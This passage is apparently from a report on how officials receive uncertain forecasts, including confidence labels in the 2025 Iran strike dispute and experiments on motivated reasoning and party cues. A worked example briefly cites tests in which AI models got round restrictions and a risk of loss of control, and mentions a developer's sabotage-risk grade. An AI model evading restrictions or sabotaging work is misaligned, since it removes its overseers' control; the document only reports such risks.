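These answers are understandable, because people who know a subject well can usually be more precise about it, and a precise forecast is more useful. The researchers give the example of a forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35°C and +35°C, which is almost certainly true but doesn't help anyone decide what to pack. But a forecaster can also produce a narrow range by ignoring what might go wrong. If one adviser tells a minister that AI will match human workers between 2032 and 2038, and another says between 2029 and 2060, the minister may well think the first is the real expert.

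This seems to conflict with the finding that giving a range reduces trust only slightly, but only Løhre's participants could compare ranges. They saw two side by side, whereas each person in the British unemployment studies saw one at most. In those studies, halving or doubling the range's width made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. A wide range probably loses credibility mainly when someone else offers a narrower one, which usually happens in a public argument about AI.

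Stating the probability attached to the range helps. Løhre and colleagues describe a later study in which most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability. They also suggest giving two ranges, though this makes the message more complicated. The second adviser could say "I am 90% sure that it will be between 2029 and 2060, and 50% sure that it will be between 2034 and 2045." The minister can then see that this adviser is also willing to give a narrower range, but with less confidence.

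### "Low confidence" in June 2025

Intelligence agencies often express uncertainty with a label instead of a range. American analysts attach "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence to a judgement to show how well supported it is. A dispute in 2025 showed how a reader who dislikes a judgement can use that label against it.

On 21 June 2025, Washington time, American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" them. Within about a day, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, judged that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The assessment leaked. In Defense One's *US strike set back Iran's nuclear effort a few months* (2025), a senior DIA official calls it preliminary, "low confidence" and "not a final conclusion", and says the agency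 had not yet been able to examine the sites.

The administration centred its reply on the low-confidence label. The White House's *CNN Spews Fake News Based on Leaked Low-Confidence Intel* (2025) dismissed the assessment and repeated that the result was "Total Obliteration". At a press conference the next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went through the DIA's other caveats, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025). The DIA's analysts had written that they would need weeks to gather the necessary data, that there were gaps in the information and that they had not coordinated with other agencies. They had also relied on several "linchpin" assumptions, meaning premises on which the whole judgement depended.

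Those criticisms were fair, because no president should treat a day-old report as final. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*, which accuses the administration of politicising intelligence, agrees that the DIA's assessment was early and uncoordinated, and notes that full bomb damage assessments usually take weeks. The White House also had other evidence. The CIA director cited a historically reliable source for the claim that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.

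But the label didn't support the White House's conclusion. If analysts have low confidence in "a few months", the true delay could be much longer or somewhat shorter, but the label doesn't make total destruction more likely than a one-year delay. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the day after the strikes that it was "way too early" to comment on whether Iran still had any nuclear capability. If he was right, it was also too early to announce obliteration. Officials demanded stronger evidence for the unwelcome estimate than for the welcome one.

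The two sides were also partly describing different things. The CIA's director described the time needed to rebuild facilities, while the DIA described the delay to the whole programme. Just Security points out that Iran would not need to rebuild all three sites to make a weapon, so both statements could be true.

Later estimates fell between the two positions. In July 2025 the Pentagon said the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports the intelligence agencies' view, as people familiar with it described it in May 2026. Before the strikes, the agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated about nine months to a year, which implies a delay of around six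 months, much closer to the DIA's first figure than to "years". The question is still open. In March 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, as Hall and Schneid (2026) reported. UN inspectors still could not say where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone.

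Trump might well have rejected the DIA's assessment even if it had been labelled "high confidence". He had staked much of his reputation on the strikes, and a week earlier he had publicly criticised Gabbard for testifying to Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But the "low confidence" label let officials present the rejection as a point about method and cite the DIA itself in support. Fox News noted that the term is common on initial assessments, so any agency that reports quickly and honestly will give its critics the same argument.

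### Three meanings of confidence

A decision-maker who sees a "low confidence" label learns that something is wrong with the basis of a judgement, but not what. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser) proposes replacing the label with three separate statements.

The first is the reliability of the available evidence, or how much the judgement depends on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. The engineer and the factory visitor who both put a valve's chance of failure at 10% differed in this way. Strictly, the difference shouldn't change a decision that depends on expected costs and benefits, since the probability is the same. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that it still matters because many people think a government needs concrete evidence before it harms someone. A company facing a costly AI rule could also demand concrete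 evidence.

In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush that a building in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he could give this judgement only with low confidence because the agency hadn't found the programme's other parts. Bush decided against a strike, saying that his policy required an imminent threat. Hayden thought the programme almost certainly existed but had weak evidence for it, and Bush didn't take low confidence to mean that it probably didn't exist.

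The second statement concerns the range of reasonable opinion, meaning how far informed people could differ. While American officials were assessing whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95% and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, the deputy director explained that counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after recent successes, while his own experience with the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama learned more from this explanation than he could have from a single label such as "moderate confidence".

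The third, responsiveness to new information, is how much the estimate could change if analysts kept working on it. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to find out more. By the following spring, officials had run out of feasible ways to do so, and the people inside might have left at any time. The evidence was still circumstantial, but there was nothing more to gain by waiting, and Obama ordered the raid.

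The caveats in the DIA report fit these headings well. The gaps and linchpin assumptions concerned the estimate's reliability. Because the agencies had not coordinated, nobody yet knew the range of opinion across them. Weeks of further data were still to come, so the estimate was very responsive to new information. This was the strongest of the three reasons to wait before relying on the estimate, and it applied to every claim about the strikes.

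Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the idea on 223 people at the National War College in Washington, mostly American military officers, with some civilian officials and officers from other countries. Each person read about three decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a limit on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the rescue, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a particular compound at 60% or 75%. The text then gave one of two versions of each statement about that estimate, for example that there was little reliable evidence for it or a lot. Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether decision-makers should approve the plan, whether they should first gather more information, and whether the action would be ethically troubling or hard to defend in public.

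The probability, the level of disagreement and the responsiveness to new information each had a significant effect on officials' support for action, and the effect of reliability fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness affected willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected any other answer. When analysts thought that more study could change their estimate, average support for waiting was 5.2 to 5.3, whether or not they disagreed. When they thought it would not, support was 5.0 if they disagreed and 4.3 if they mostly agreed. So officials were, sensibly, most willing to act when analysts mostly agreed and did not expect more study to change their estimate.

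In a second experiment, 1,000 online participants with no special training made political forecasts and rated each one on all three counts. They gave the same rating to all three only 17% of the time. On Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 election, they thought their evidence was unusually reliable and their view unlikely to change, but also that reasonable people would disagree, so a single label would have left out part of their assessment.

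Neither experiment shows that the three statements hold up against a hostile reader. No group at the War College saw a bare "low confidence" label, so the researchers couldn't compare the two formats, and the officials had no stake in the invented hostage scenario. Hegseth had the DIA's detailed caveats and used every one. A forecaster who splits confidence into three statements may supply three objections instead of one. But each objection is then specific enough to answer, and a colleague, a journalist or a legislator can ask whether it supports the conclusion the official wants.

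### An AI estimate written both ways

Suppose a government unit has to brief a minister on a safeguard against losing control of an AI system. It could write:

> There is about a 10% chance that an AI system outside its developer's control will do £50 billion of damage in this country before the end of 2031 (low confidence).

A minister who doesn't want to pay can take the words in brackets to mean that the real chance is lower, or that the unit should come back when it is sure. With the three parts stated, the same estimate might read:

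> We put the chance at about 10%. Nothing like this has happened before, so we have little direct evidence. The figure comes mainly from tests in which AI models got round restrictions, and from our judgement of how often they would do so in real use. Our eight assessors worked separately and gave figures from 4% to 25%. Trials that finish in March could change our estimate, most likely to about 5% but possibly to about 20%. After that, we don't expect more study to change it much before 2028.

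The minister can still complain about the thin evidence or quote the 4%, but it is now harder to treat "low confidence" as a reason to expect good news. If the unit's 10% is consistent with its own expectations, it must equal the average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances. With results of 5% and 20%, those chances must be two in three and one in three, since 2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 20% = 10%. An assessor who expected the trials to lower the estimate on average should already have given a lower one.

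The minister can also use the briefing to work out whether to wait for the trials. For the earlier £1 billion safeguard, the threshold is 2%. Both possible results are higher than that, so the trials can't change the decision and there is no reason to wait. If the safeguard costs £5 billion, the threshold is 10%, and the trials would determine whether the safeguard is worth buying. A minister who asks to wait until March would then have a good argument, provided the risk in the meantime is small.

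## What experiments with officials and legislators show

Officials might handle an unwelcome estimate better or worse than the students and online volunteers in most of these experiments. They read evidence as part of their job, and their mistakes have greater consequences, but they also tend to hold stronger political views than other people and have promises to keep. Researchers have tested several groups who hold power or advise those who do. Where they also tested the public, the officials usually made the same mistakes to about the same degree.

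### Words and percentages in a hostage rescue

In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Many intelligence professionals fear that a figure makes a guess look scientific, so that decision-makers act on it too readily. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested that fear on 407 officials at two American military colleges and 3,017 online volunteers. About three in five of the officials were American officers at or just below the rank of colonel. The rest were foreign officers and civilians from bodies such as the intelligence agencies and the State Department.

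In one scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers, and analysts have traced them to a compound in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, that a special forces raid was "very likely" to rescue them alive if they were, that there was an "even chance" of American casualties, and that harm to civilians was "unlikely". Others read the same text with 65%, 80%, 50% and 35% in place of those phrases. Everyone then rated their support for the raid, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales.

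In an experiment with 199 officials at Air University, percentages lowered average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The percentages made officials more cautious, the opposite of what critics had feared.

The effect looks weaker at the National War College overall, but results were very similar in all three samples on the neutral version of the rescue, which is all the Air University officials read. The 208 War College officials read three scenarios (the rescue, a drone strike and help for another country's security forces), each in a pessimistic, neutral or optimistic version. Across all of them, percentages lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

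| Change in support when percentages replaced words | War College | Air University | Online volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.92 | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| Drone strike, neutral version | −0.55 | not asked | −0.86 |
| Aid to security forces, neutral version | +0.19 | not asked | −0.45 |
| All scenarios and versions | −0.10 | not asked | −0.45 |

Of the War College figures in the table, only the one for the rescue is statistically significant. The evidence for the effect is therefore fairly strong for one kind of decision, but it is unclear how far the effect extends to others.

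The two groups may also have pictured missions with different odds. To check some of their results, Friedman and colleagues used an older review of what people usually mean by such phrases, which puts "likely" at 69%, "very likely" at 85% and "unlikely" at 16%. A reader who understood the phrases that way would give the raid a 59% chance of saving the hostages (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16% chance of harming civilians. The percentages shown to the other group put these chances at 52% and 35%, so some of that group's extra caution may have been a reasonable response to worse odds. Confusion is a less likely explanation, since the people who read percentages felt slightly more confident about their decisions, although that difference could be chance.

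Giving officials a percentage keeps them from mistaking a 35% risk for a 16% one, but it won't necessarily lead to a safer decision. In the experiment, percentages reduced support for the proposed action. They might therefore make officials slower to let an AI system decide benefit claims, or slower to buy an expensive safeguard. The probabilities in the rescue scenario were also far higher than most estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

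### When officials write the numbers

Percentages did some harm when officials made the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, the War College officials and 1,561 online volunteers judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Most of the statements had known answers, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. A few were forecasts, such as whether Syria's president would be dead or out of the country within six months. Half of the participants answered in percentages, and half chose one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain".

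The researchers gave each answer a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and 1 if the statement is true, or 0 if it is false. An answer of 90% scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

To compare percentages with phrases fairly, the researchers converted the phrases into numbers and rounded the percentages to match. Officials who had used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who had used phrases, and volunteers who had used percentages scored 11% worse. Other ways of converting the phrases shrank the officials' gap to between 6% and 11%. People using percentages did worse because they were too certain, and they did worst when they were most certain. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points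 for their phrases. The phrases may have helped by accident, because "remote" covered everything up to 14% in this scheme but sounds more extreme, so people may have avoided it.

The weakest assessors caused most of the gap between words and percentages. Among participants who scored better than the median, the difference was not significant. Friedman and colleagues also point to a forecasting project in which an hour of training markedly reduced overconfidence. A government that asks its staff to estimate AI risk in percentages should therefore train them first and score them on questions that resolve soon. Otherwise, it may collect many answers near 0% from people who would have been closer to the truth if they had written "unlikely".

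### Danish councillors and unwelcome data

In the rescue scenario, nobody had much reason to prefer one answer. Danish local politics offers a better test of how such preferences matter, because councils run schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and their members disagree about whether public or private providers do these things better.

For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues invited all 2,445 Danish councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The councillors gave their views on public and private services and later saw an invented table like the one in Kahan's gun-control puzzle. At one school 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, and at the other 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The first school had more satisfied parents, but the second had a higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 77%.

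When the providers were called A and B, between 73% and 77% of councillors picked the better one, and their politics made no difference. When the labels said "public" and "private", politics mattered a great deal. Among councillors whose views fitted the data best, between 84% and 98% answered correctly, depending on the service and on which provider did better. Among those whose views fitted worst, between 38% and 61% did. One of the four comparisons was not statistically significant, but the difference was in the same direction. When 1,006 ordinary Danes later took the same test, the bias was about the same size.

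So a preference can mislead a reader even when, as here, the data have only one right answer.

In a third test, on rehabilitation, Baekgaard and colleagues gave the councillors one, three or five rows of data, all favouring the same provider. They expected the extra evidence to overcome people's resistance. Instead, when the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who welcomed that result and those who didn't grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. The share of correct answers rose from 77% to 92% among those who welcomed the result and barely changed among the others. The gap grew by about as much when the public provider was better, but that increase could be due to chance.

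One reason may be that a councillor with five rows had twenty numbers to work through. This experiment suggests that if a forecaster's estimate is poorly received, sending more tables would mostly persuade people who already agree. It would probably be better to calculate the percentages for the reader and write "84% against 77%", although the researchers didn't test that.

Prior beliefs could explain some of this, but the researchers had told everyone to judge only by the data shown, and they think motivated reasoning is the more likely explanation. Most of the councillors were part-time politicians, and the schools were fictional, so a national minister with a career at stake could be more or less biased than they were.

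Asking politicians to justify their judgements may not help much. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements reasoned more carefully. *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* reports a test of this with Danish local politicians and members of the public, who evaluated schools and care for the elderly. Both groups were clearly biased, but the politicians were more resistant to the attempt to correct them. This is the clearest difference between politicians and the public in these studies. Politicians may be so used to defending positions that they respond to a request for reasons by defending the view they already hold.

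### Advisers who are supposed to be impartial

Most ministers see only a civil servant's interpretation of the data. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development (DfID), which ran the country's foreign aid. DfID staff worked under a code that requires objectivity and impartiality.

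Some participants were told that Kahan's table came from a study of a skin cream, and 65% interpreted it correctly. The others were told that the same numbers came from a study of whether raising the minimum wage helps the poorest, and 45% interpreted them correctly, which is worse than guessing. Economists did better than their colleagues on both versions, but their accuracy was also lower on the minimum wage version, by about as much.

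Ideology explains only part of that fall. The staff placed themselves on a ten-point scale between wanting more equal incomes and wanting larger differences as a reward for effort. People at either end were 6 or 7 points less likely than people in the middle to read an unwelcome result correctly, but the drop from skin cream to minimum wage was 20 points. The minimum-wage text was also more complicated, and it described an observational study, while the skin-cream text described an experiment. The researchers adjusted for how good people thought each study was, but that adjustment may not account for how hard the text was to follow.

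The same staff were much more sensitive to how a risk was described. They read about a disease expected to infect 12,000 people and chose between two treatments. Some read that the first would save 4,000 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of these, 22% recommended the second treatment. Others read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first treatment 8,000 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that no one would die and a two-in-three chance that everyone would. Of these, 65% recommended the second treatment. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment with students, the figures were 28% and 78%. The survey overlapped with the 2014 Ebola epidemic, so the question was close to decisions aid officials were facing.

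Choices about AI can also be worded as gains or as losses. Suppose that releasing a model now has a 90% chance of bringing in £10 billion and a 10% chance of bringing in nothing, while a delay would bring in £9 billion for certain. A briefing could truthfully say that the delay secures £9 billion or that it costs £1 billion. The wording might matter less here than in the experiment, because the experiment's gamble was much less likely to succeed and people often pay to avoid a small chance of a large loss. The cautious course is to include both descriptions.

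At a retreat, 81 DfID economists answered both questions alone in the morning, then discussed and answered them in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the minimum-wage table rose by 12%, though some of this may have come from seeing the table twice. The gap in answers between the two descriptions of the disease did not shrink. Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion works when a right answer is obvious once someone points it out. This is true of a misread table, but a choice between a certain loss and a gamble depends on what people value, and neither member of a pair had seen the other wording.

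### Good news and wide intervals

Officials who receive an estimate usually already have their own, so it matters how much they revise it. Vivalt and Coville (*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, 2023) measured this among 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff.

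Participants began by spreading probabilities over the possible effects of a programme, such as paying poor families to keep their children in school. They then saw results from two invented studies, which were better or worse than they had expected and which came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Finally they gave their probabilities again. The researchers summarised each person's change of mind with a weight, *k*:

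new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (evidence − old estimate)

Someone who expected a gain of 2 percentage points, saw evidence for 4 and moved to 3 has a *k* of 0.5. In the standard theory of rational updating, *k* depends on how uncertain the person was and how uncertain the evidence is:

*k* = *V*(old) / (*V*(old) + *V*(evidence))

where *V* is the variance, a measure of spread. Strong evidence has a small variance and should move people a lot, and weak evidence should move them little. Whether the evidence is welcome doesn't appear in the formula.

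In practice, participants gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news in the analysis that allowed for some noise in their answers. In a stricter analysis, which kept only weights between 0 and 1, the difference was about 0.08 and could be due to chance. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but the evidence for this is weaker, since only one of the three main tests reached significance. The researchers estimate that after seeing six typical studies, a person with these two habits would expect an effect of 4.5 points, where a rational updater with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1, and would give a range about 31% too narrow.

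The study found no sign that the policymakers were more biased than the researchers, though it included only about 84 policymakers. The policymakers started out expecting programmes to work better than the researchers did, and they were more certain of their expectations, although they knew less about the evidence.

What counts as good news about AI depends on the listener. A minister who hopes not to regulate would welcome a lower risk estimate. Suppose this minister starts at 10% and gives a weight of 0.40 to bad news and 0.57 to good news, which reproduces the gap of 0.17. A report that puts the risk at 15% would raise the minister's estimate to 12%, and a report that puts it at 5% would lower it to about 7.2%. This bias is too small to explain a disagreement by a factor of a hundred, so officials who disagree that much must have started far apart or heard very different evidence.

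In another part of the study, 308 people divided real money between cash payments, school meals and further research. When the results for cash payments had wide intervals, they gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more. People who are slow to use an interval when they revise a belief may therefore still act on it when they spend money. Participants also gave more weight to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval, and when they saw the range of the middle half of the results as well as the full interval. For METR's time horizons, this would mean printing the number of long tasks next to the interval.

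### Legislators who followed the evidence

Other studies of politicians have found much less resistance. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them expert findings on policy questions. The policymakers moved their views towards the findings, whether or not these suited them.

Adam Zelizer briefed working legislators in an experiment described in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Zelizer worked for a caucus in a Southern state's legislature, prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. Each heard about four of the bills, which Zelizer had picked at random, so any difference in support between the briefed and unbriefed bills must come from the briefings or from chance. The Niskanen Center presents the work as an optimistic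 account of lawmakers.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Danish ones. Lee's respondents received a conclusion, while the councillors had to extract one from a table designed to mislead a hasty reader. Zelizer's legislators heard a briefing in person from someone working for their own caucus. Legislators vote on hundreds of bills a year and can't have firm views on all of them, so a briefing may often reach a legislator who has no position to defend. If that is right, an estimate of AI risk will have most influence on officials who have not yet taken a public position, and there may be fewer such officials every year.

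### What researchers have asked officials about AI

The one large experiment on AI with legislators measured attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, whom the police had wrongly identified by facial recognition, or the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others offered neutral facts with a fact sheet. A control group got only basic information about the think tank. The researchers counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or the fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

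Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. Stories therefore worked at least as well as expert information, although people in this field often assume that legislators mostly lack technical knowledge. Schiff and Schiff report that messages about ethics drew as much interest as messages about the economy, regardless of party. Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed any law on AI.

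A click doesn't show what a legislator believed afterwards. Legislators could read the story of the wrongful arrest without being persuaded, or open the fact sheet to look for mistakes. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT's release, when AI was a new subject for most state politicians. The finding is useful to a forecaster trying to get a meeting, but the story that gets the meeting may then influence the legislator more than the probability does, as it did with Dieckmann's less numerate readers.

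*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in 2023, after its release. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. These surveys were not experiments and can't isolate the cause, but the timing suggests that seeing the technology at work can persuade officials more quickly than most briefings do.

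Democrats and Republicans in the survey largely agreed about what AI would do and disagreed more about policy, so party seems to have influenced their policy preferences more than their forecasts. About a quarter of respondents had no view on how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, compared with 30% who felt ready. Officials who admit they don't know are in some ways the ideal readers of an estimate. But 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, which gives them little reason to study a range.

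*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often saw technology as making workers more productive, and they favoured long-term policies. The constituents were more likely to see it as replacing workers, and they wanted protection from immediate harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the make-up of the two groups. Experience may explain part of it, since politicians in places hit hard by earlier automation were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits. A forecaster who tells a Canadian mayor that AI will be able to do most office tasks by 2035 may mean that jobs are at risk, but the mayor may take it to mean that office workers will become more productive.

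None of these studies gave officials a probability of AI catastrophe and measured what they did with it. The closest is a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, on a question about extinction or severe disempowerment adapted from a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The AI researchers' median had been 5%. The audience had chosen to attend and the question differed slightly, so the gap doesn't show what the wider public thinks, let alone ministers. It does show how much listeners' starting beliefs matter. A briefing that put the risk at 10% would have been good news to most of that audience, but it would be bad news to a legislator who had assumed the risk was close to zero.

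## How the messenger, the party and the implied remedy affect reception

A legislator who thinks the risk is near zero may understand a 10% estimate and still reject it, perhaps because of who presented it, which party it seems to be associated with, or what policy it seems to imply. Stating the estimate as a percentage instead of a phrase, or adding a range, can't remove these objections, because they aren't about the format.

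### Advisers with something to gain

Officials get much of their information about AI risk from interested parties. Developers want customers and tolerable regulation, and safety organisations raise money from people who fear a catastrophe. Both usually know more than the officials they brief. Officials should allow for these interests, but experiments suggest that people are bad at judging how much allowance to make.

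In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close sent them a suggested figure. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average, while those who earned more if it was high suggested about $20. When the researchers told the estimators that their advisers earned more for high estimates, the advisers suggested about $24. These estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were slightly higher (about $18) than those of people who didn't know about the conflict of interest (about $17).

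Professionals can also discount evidence too crudely because of who paid for it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported an experiment in which 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had. Company funding lowered doctors' willingness about as much for rigorous trials as for weak ones. An official who treated AI companies' safety tests this way would discount a careful test as heavily as a sloppy one.

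Warning people about a persuader can also protect them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports studies in which people talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views, and some read a general warning first. In one study, a further group also learned the specific motives of the model they would talk to, much as a briefing might state who employs an adviser and what the employer stands to gain. The persuader was a chatbot rather than a human adviser, though, and a warning that makes people resist bad arguments could also make them resist good ones.

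### Warnings against one's own interest

Speakers are more credible when they argue against their own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts should have less power. When he argued that they should have more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Readers presumably thought that a criminal would say this only if he believed it.

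A developer's warning about its own technology can look like a statement against its own interest, because it may frighten customers and invite regulation. It can also look self-serving. A dangerous product sounds powerful, which impresses investors, and large companies can afford to comply with strict rules that would ruin a smaller rival. Both readings are reasonable, so an official can choose the one that supports the answer they prefer.

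How much weight a warning deserves depends on how likely the developer would be to give it even if the danger were small. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and that the developer would issue a warning 80% of the time if it were. If the developer would also warn about a harmless model 20% of the time, the warning should raise the official's estimate to about 31%. If it would do so 60% of the time, because warnings are good publicity, the estimate should rise only to about 13%. The developer has a motive in both cases, so knowing the motive isn't enough to decide how far to discount the warning.

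An official who dismisses AI companies' warnings as marketing should be at least as careful with their reassurances. Anthropic's "very low" grade for the risk of sabotage served its commercial interest more clearly than a warning would have. Someone who accepts the company's low grades but rejects its warnings can't be relying only on distrust of sources with a stake in the answer, since that distrust would apply to both.

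### Messengers from one's own party

Researchers have studied party cues on many issues, such as welfare and taxes. Climate change is closely comparable to AI risk because both involve experts' forecasts of future harm. Researchers have spent years looking for climate messages that would persuade Republicans in the United States. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) combined 396 results from 76 American experiments on climate messages.

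Some of this work suggests that the messenger's party matters. In one experiment, drawing attention to prominent Republicans who accepted the scientific consensus helped to narrow the gap between the parties. Like Walster's criminal, these Republicans were also taking a position people didn't expect from them, so the effect may come from surprise as well as party loyalty. A Democratic politician who played down the risks of AI to a Democratic audience that feared them might also benefit from both.

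Other work found no such benefit. In March 2014 the political scientist Jack Zhou showed 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents one of eight persuasive messages about climate change, or a single neutral sentence. Zhou (2016) reported that the persuasive messages made people more resistant to climate action, whatever the content or source. Each of the nine groups had only about 53 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between messengers.

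The evidence is stronger that party affects people's views of a policy. In surveys from 2014 and 2016, most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018, *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*). In an experiment, the researchers asked people about either a cap-and-trade scheme, which has liberal associations, or a revenue-neutral carbon tax, which has conservative ones. Members of both parties liked either policy better when their own party backed it. Interviews with four former members of Congress suggested that politicians behave in the same way. So a legislator may accept an estimate but vote against a bill based on it because of who wrote the bill.

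People also misjudge the views of their own party. SciCommBites' *Americans Want Climate Policy* describes a 2024 study by Benjamin Lyons and Ariel Hasell, who told Republicans that more than half of fellow Republicans supported climate policies. This raised participants' support, but only briefly.

Tailoring a message to the audience's values seems to do less than many campaigners hope. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed 2026 replication of a well-known study. In the replication, environmental appeals based on conservative values did not bring liberals and conservatives closer together. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites another study in which messages tailored to conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

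The largest test of this kind, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), tried the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Democrats and Republicans responded in much the same way, although several theories predict that targeted messages will work better on their targets. No message increased donations to environmental causes. A messenger from the minister's own party may get a forecaster a hearing that the minister would otherwise refuse, but the forecaster should not expect the messenger to change the minister's estimate by much.

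### AI before the parties took sides

Party can influence how people receive an estimate only when they know which side it belongs to. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when it was still unclear which party would take which side on AI. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and examined four laws on the use of AI, passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

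Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new subject into a party fight. The first is how politicians define the problem, since "AI and racial bias" will divide them differently from "AI and China". The second is the policy tool, because binding regulation offends many people while a study group offends almost nobody. The third is who takes part. Academics whom both sides trust can keep a coalition together, while civil rights groups or technology executives may provoke opposition. The fourth is the established policy area that absorbs the subject. In the early years, advocates could steer a bill towards a quieter area and away from, say, criminal justice, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

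Compromise became harder once AI was tied to subjects the parties already disputed. Lobbying grew more coordinated, and agreement on mild measures turned into argument over stronger ones. The study is better evidence of how the early compromises worked than of how common they were. Only about 2% of invited legislators took the survey, and the study covered only bills that became law, which probably had more cross-party support than those that failed.

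Voters had still not divided much over the risk itself by late 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults from that October.

| Share of each group | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | 48.7% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| AI is very or extremely beneficial for society | 27.1% | 20.0% | 29.0% |
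| Support federal funding for AI research | 54.3% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| Support industry funding for AI research | 56.7% | 47.1% | 52.7% |

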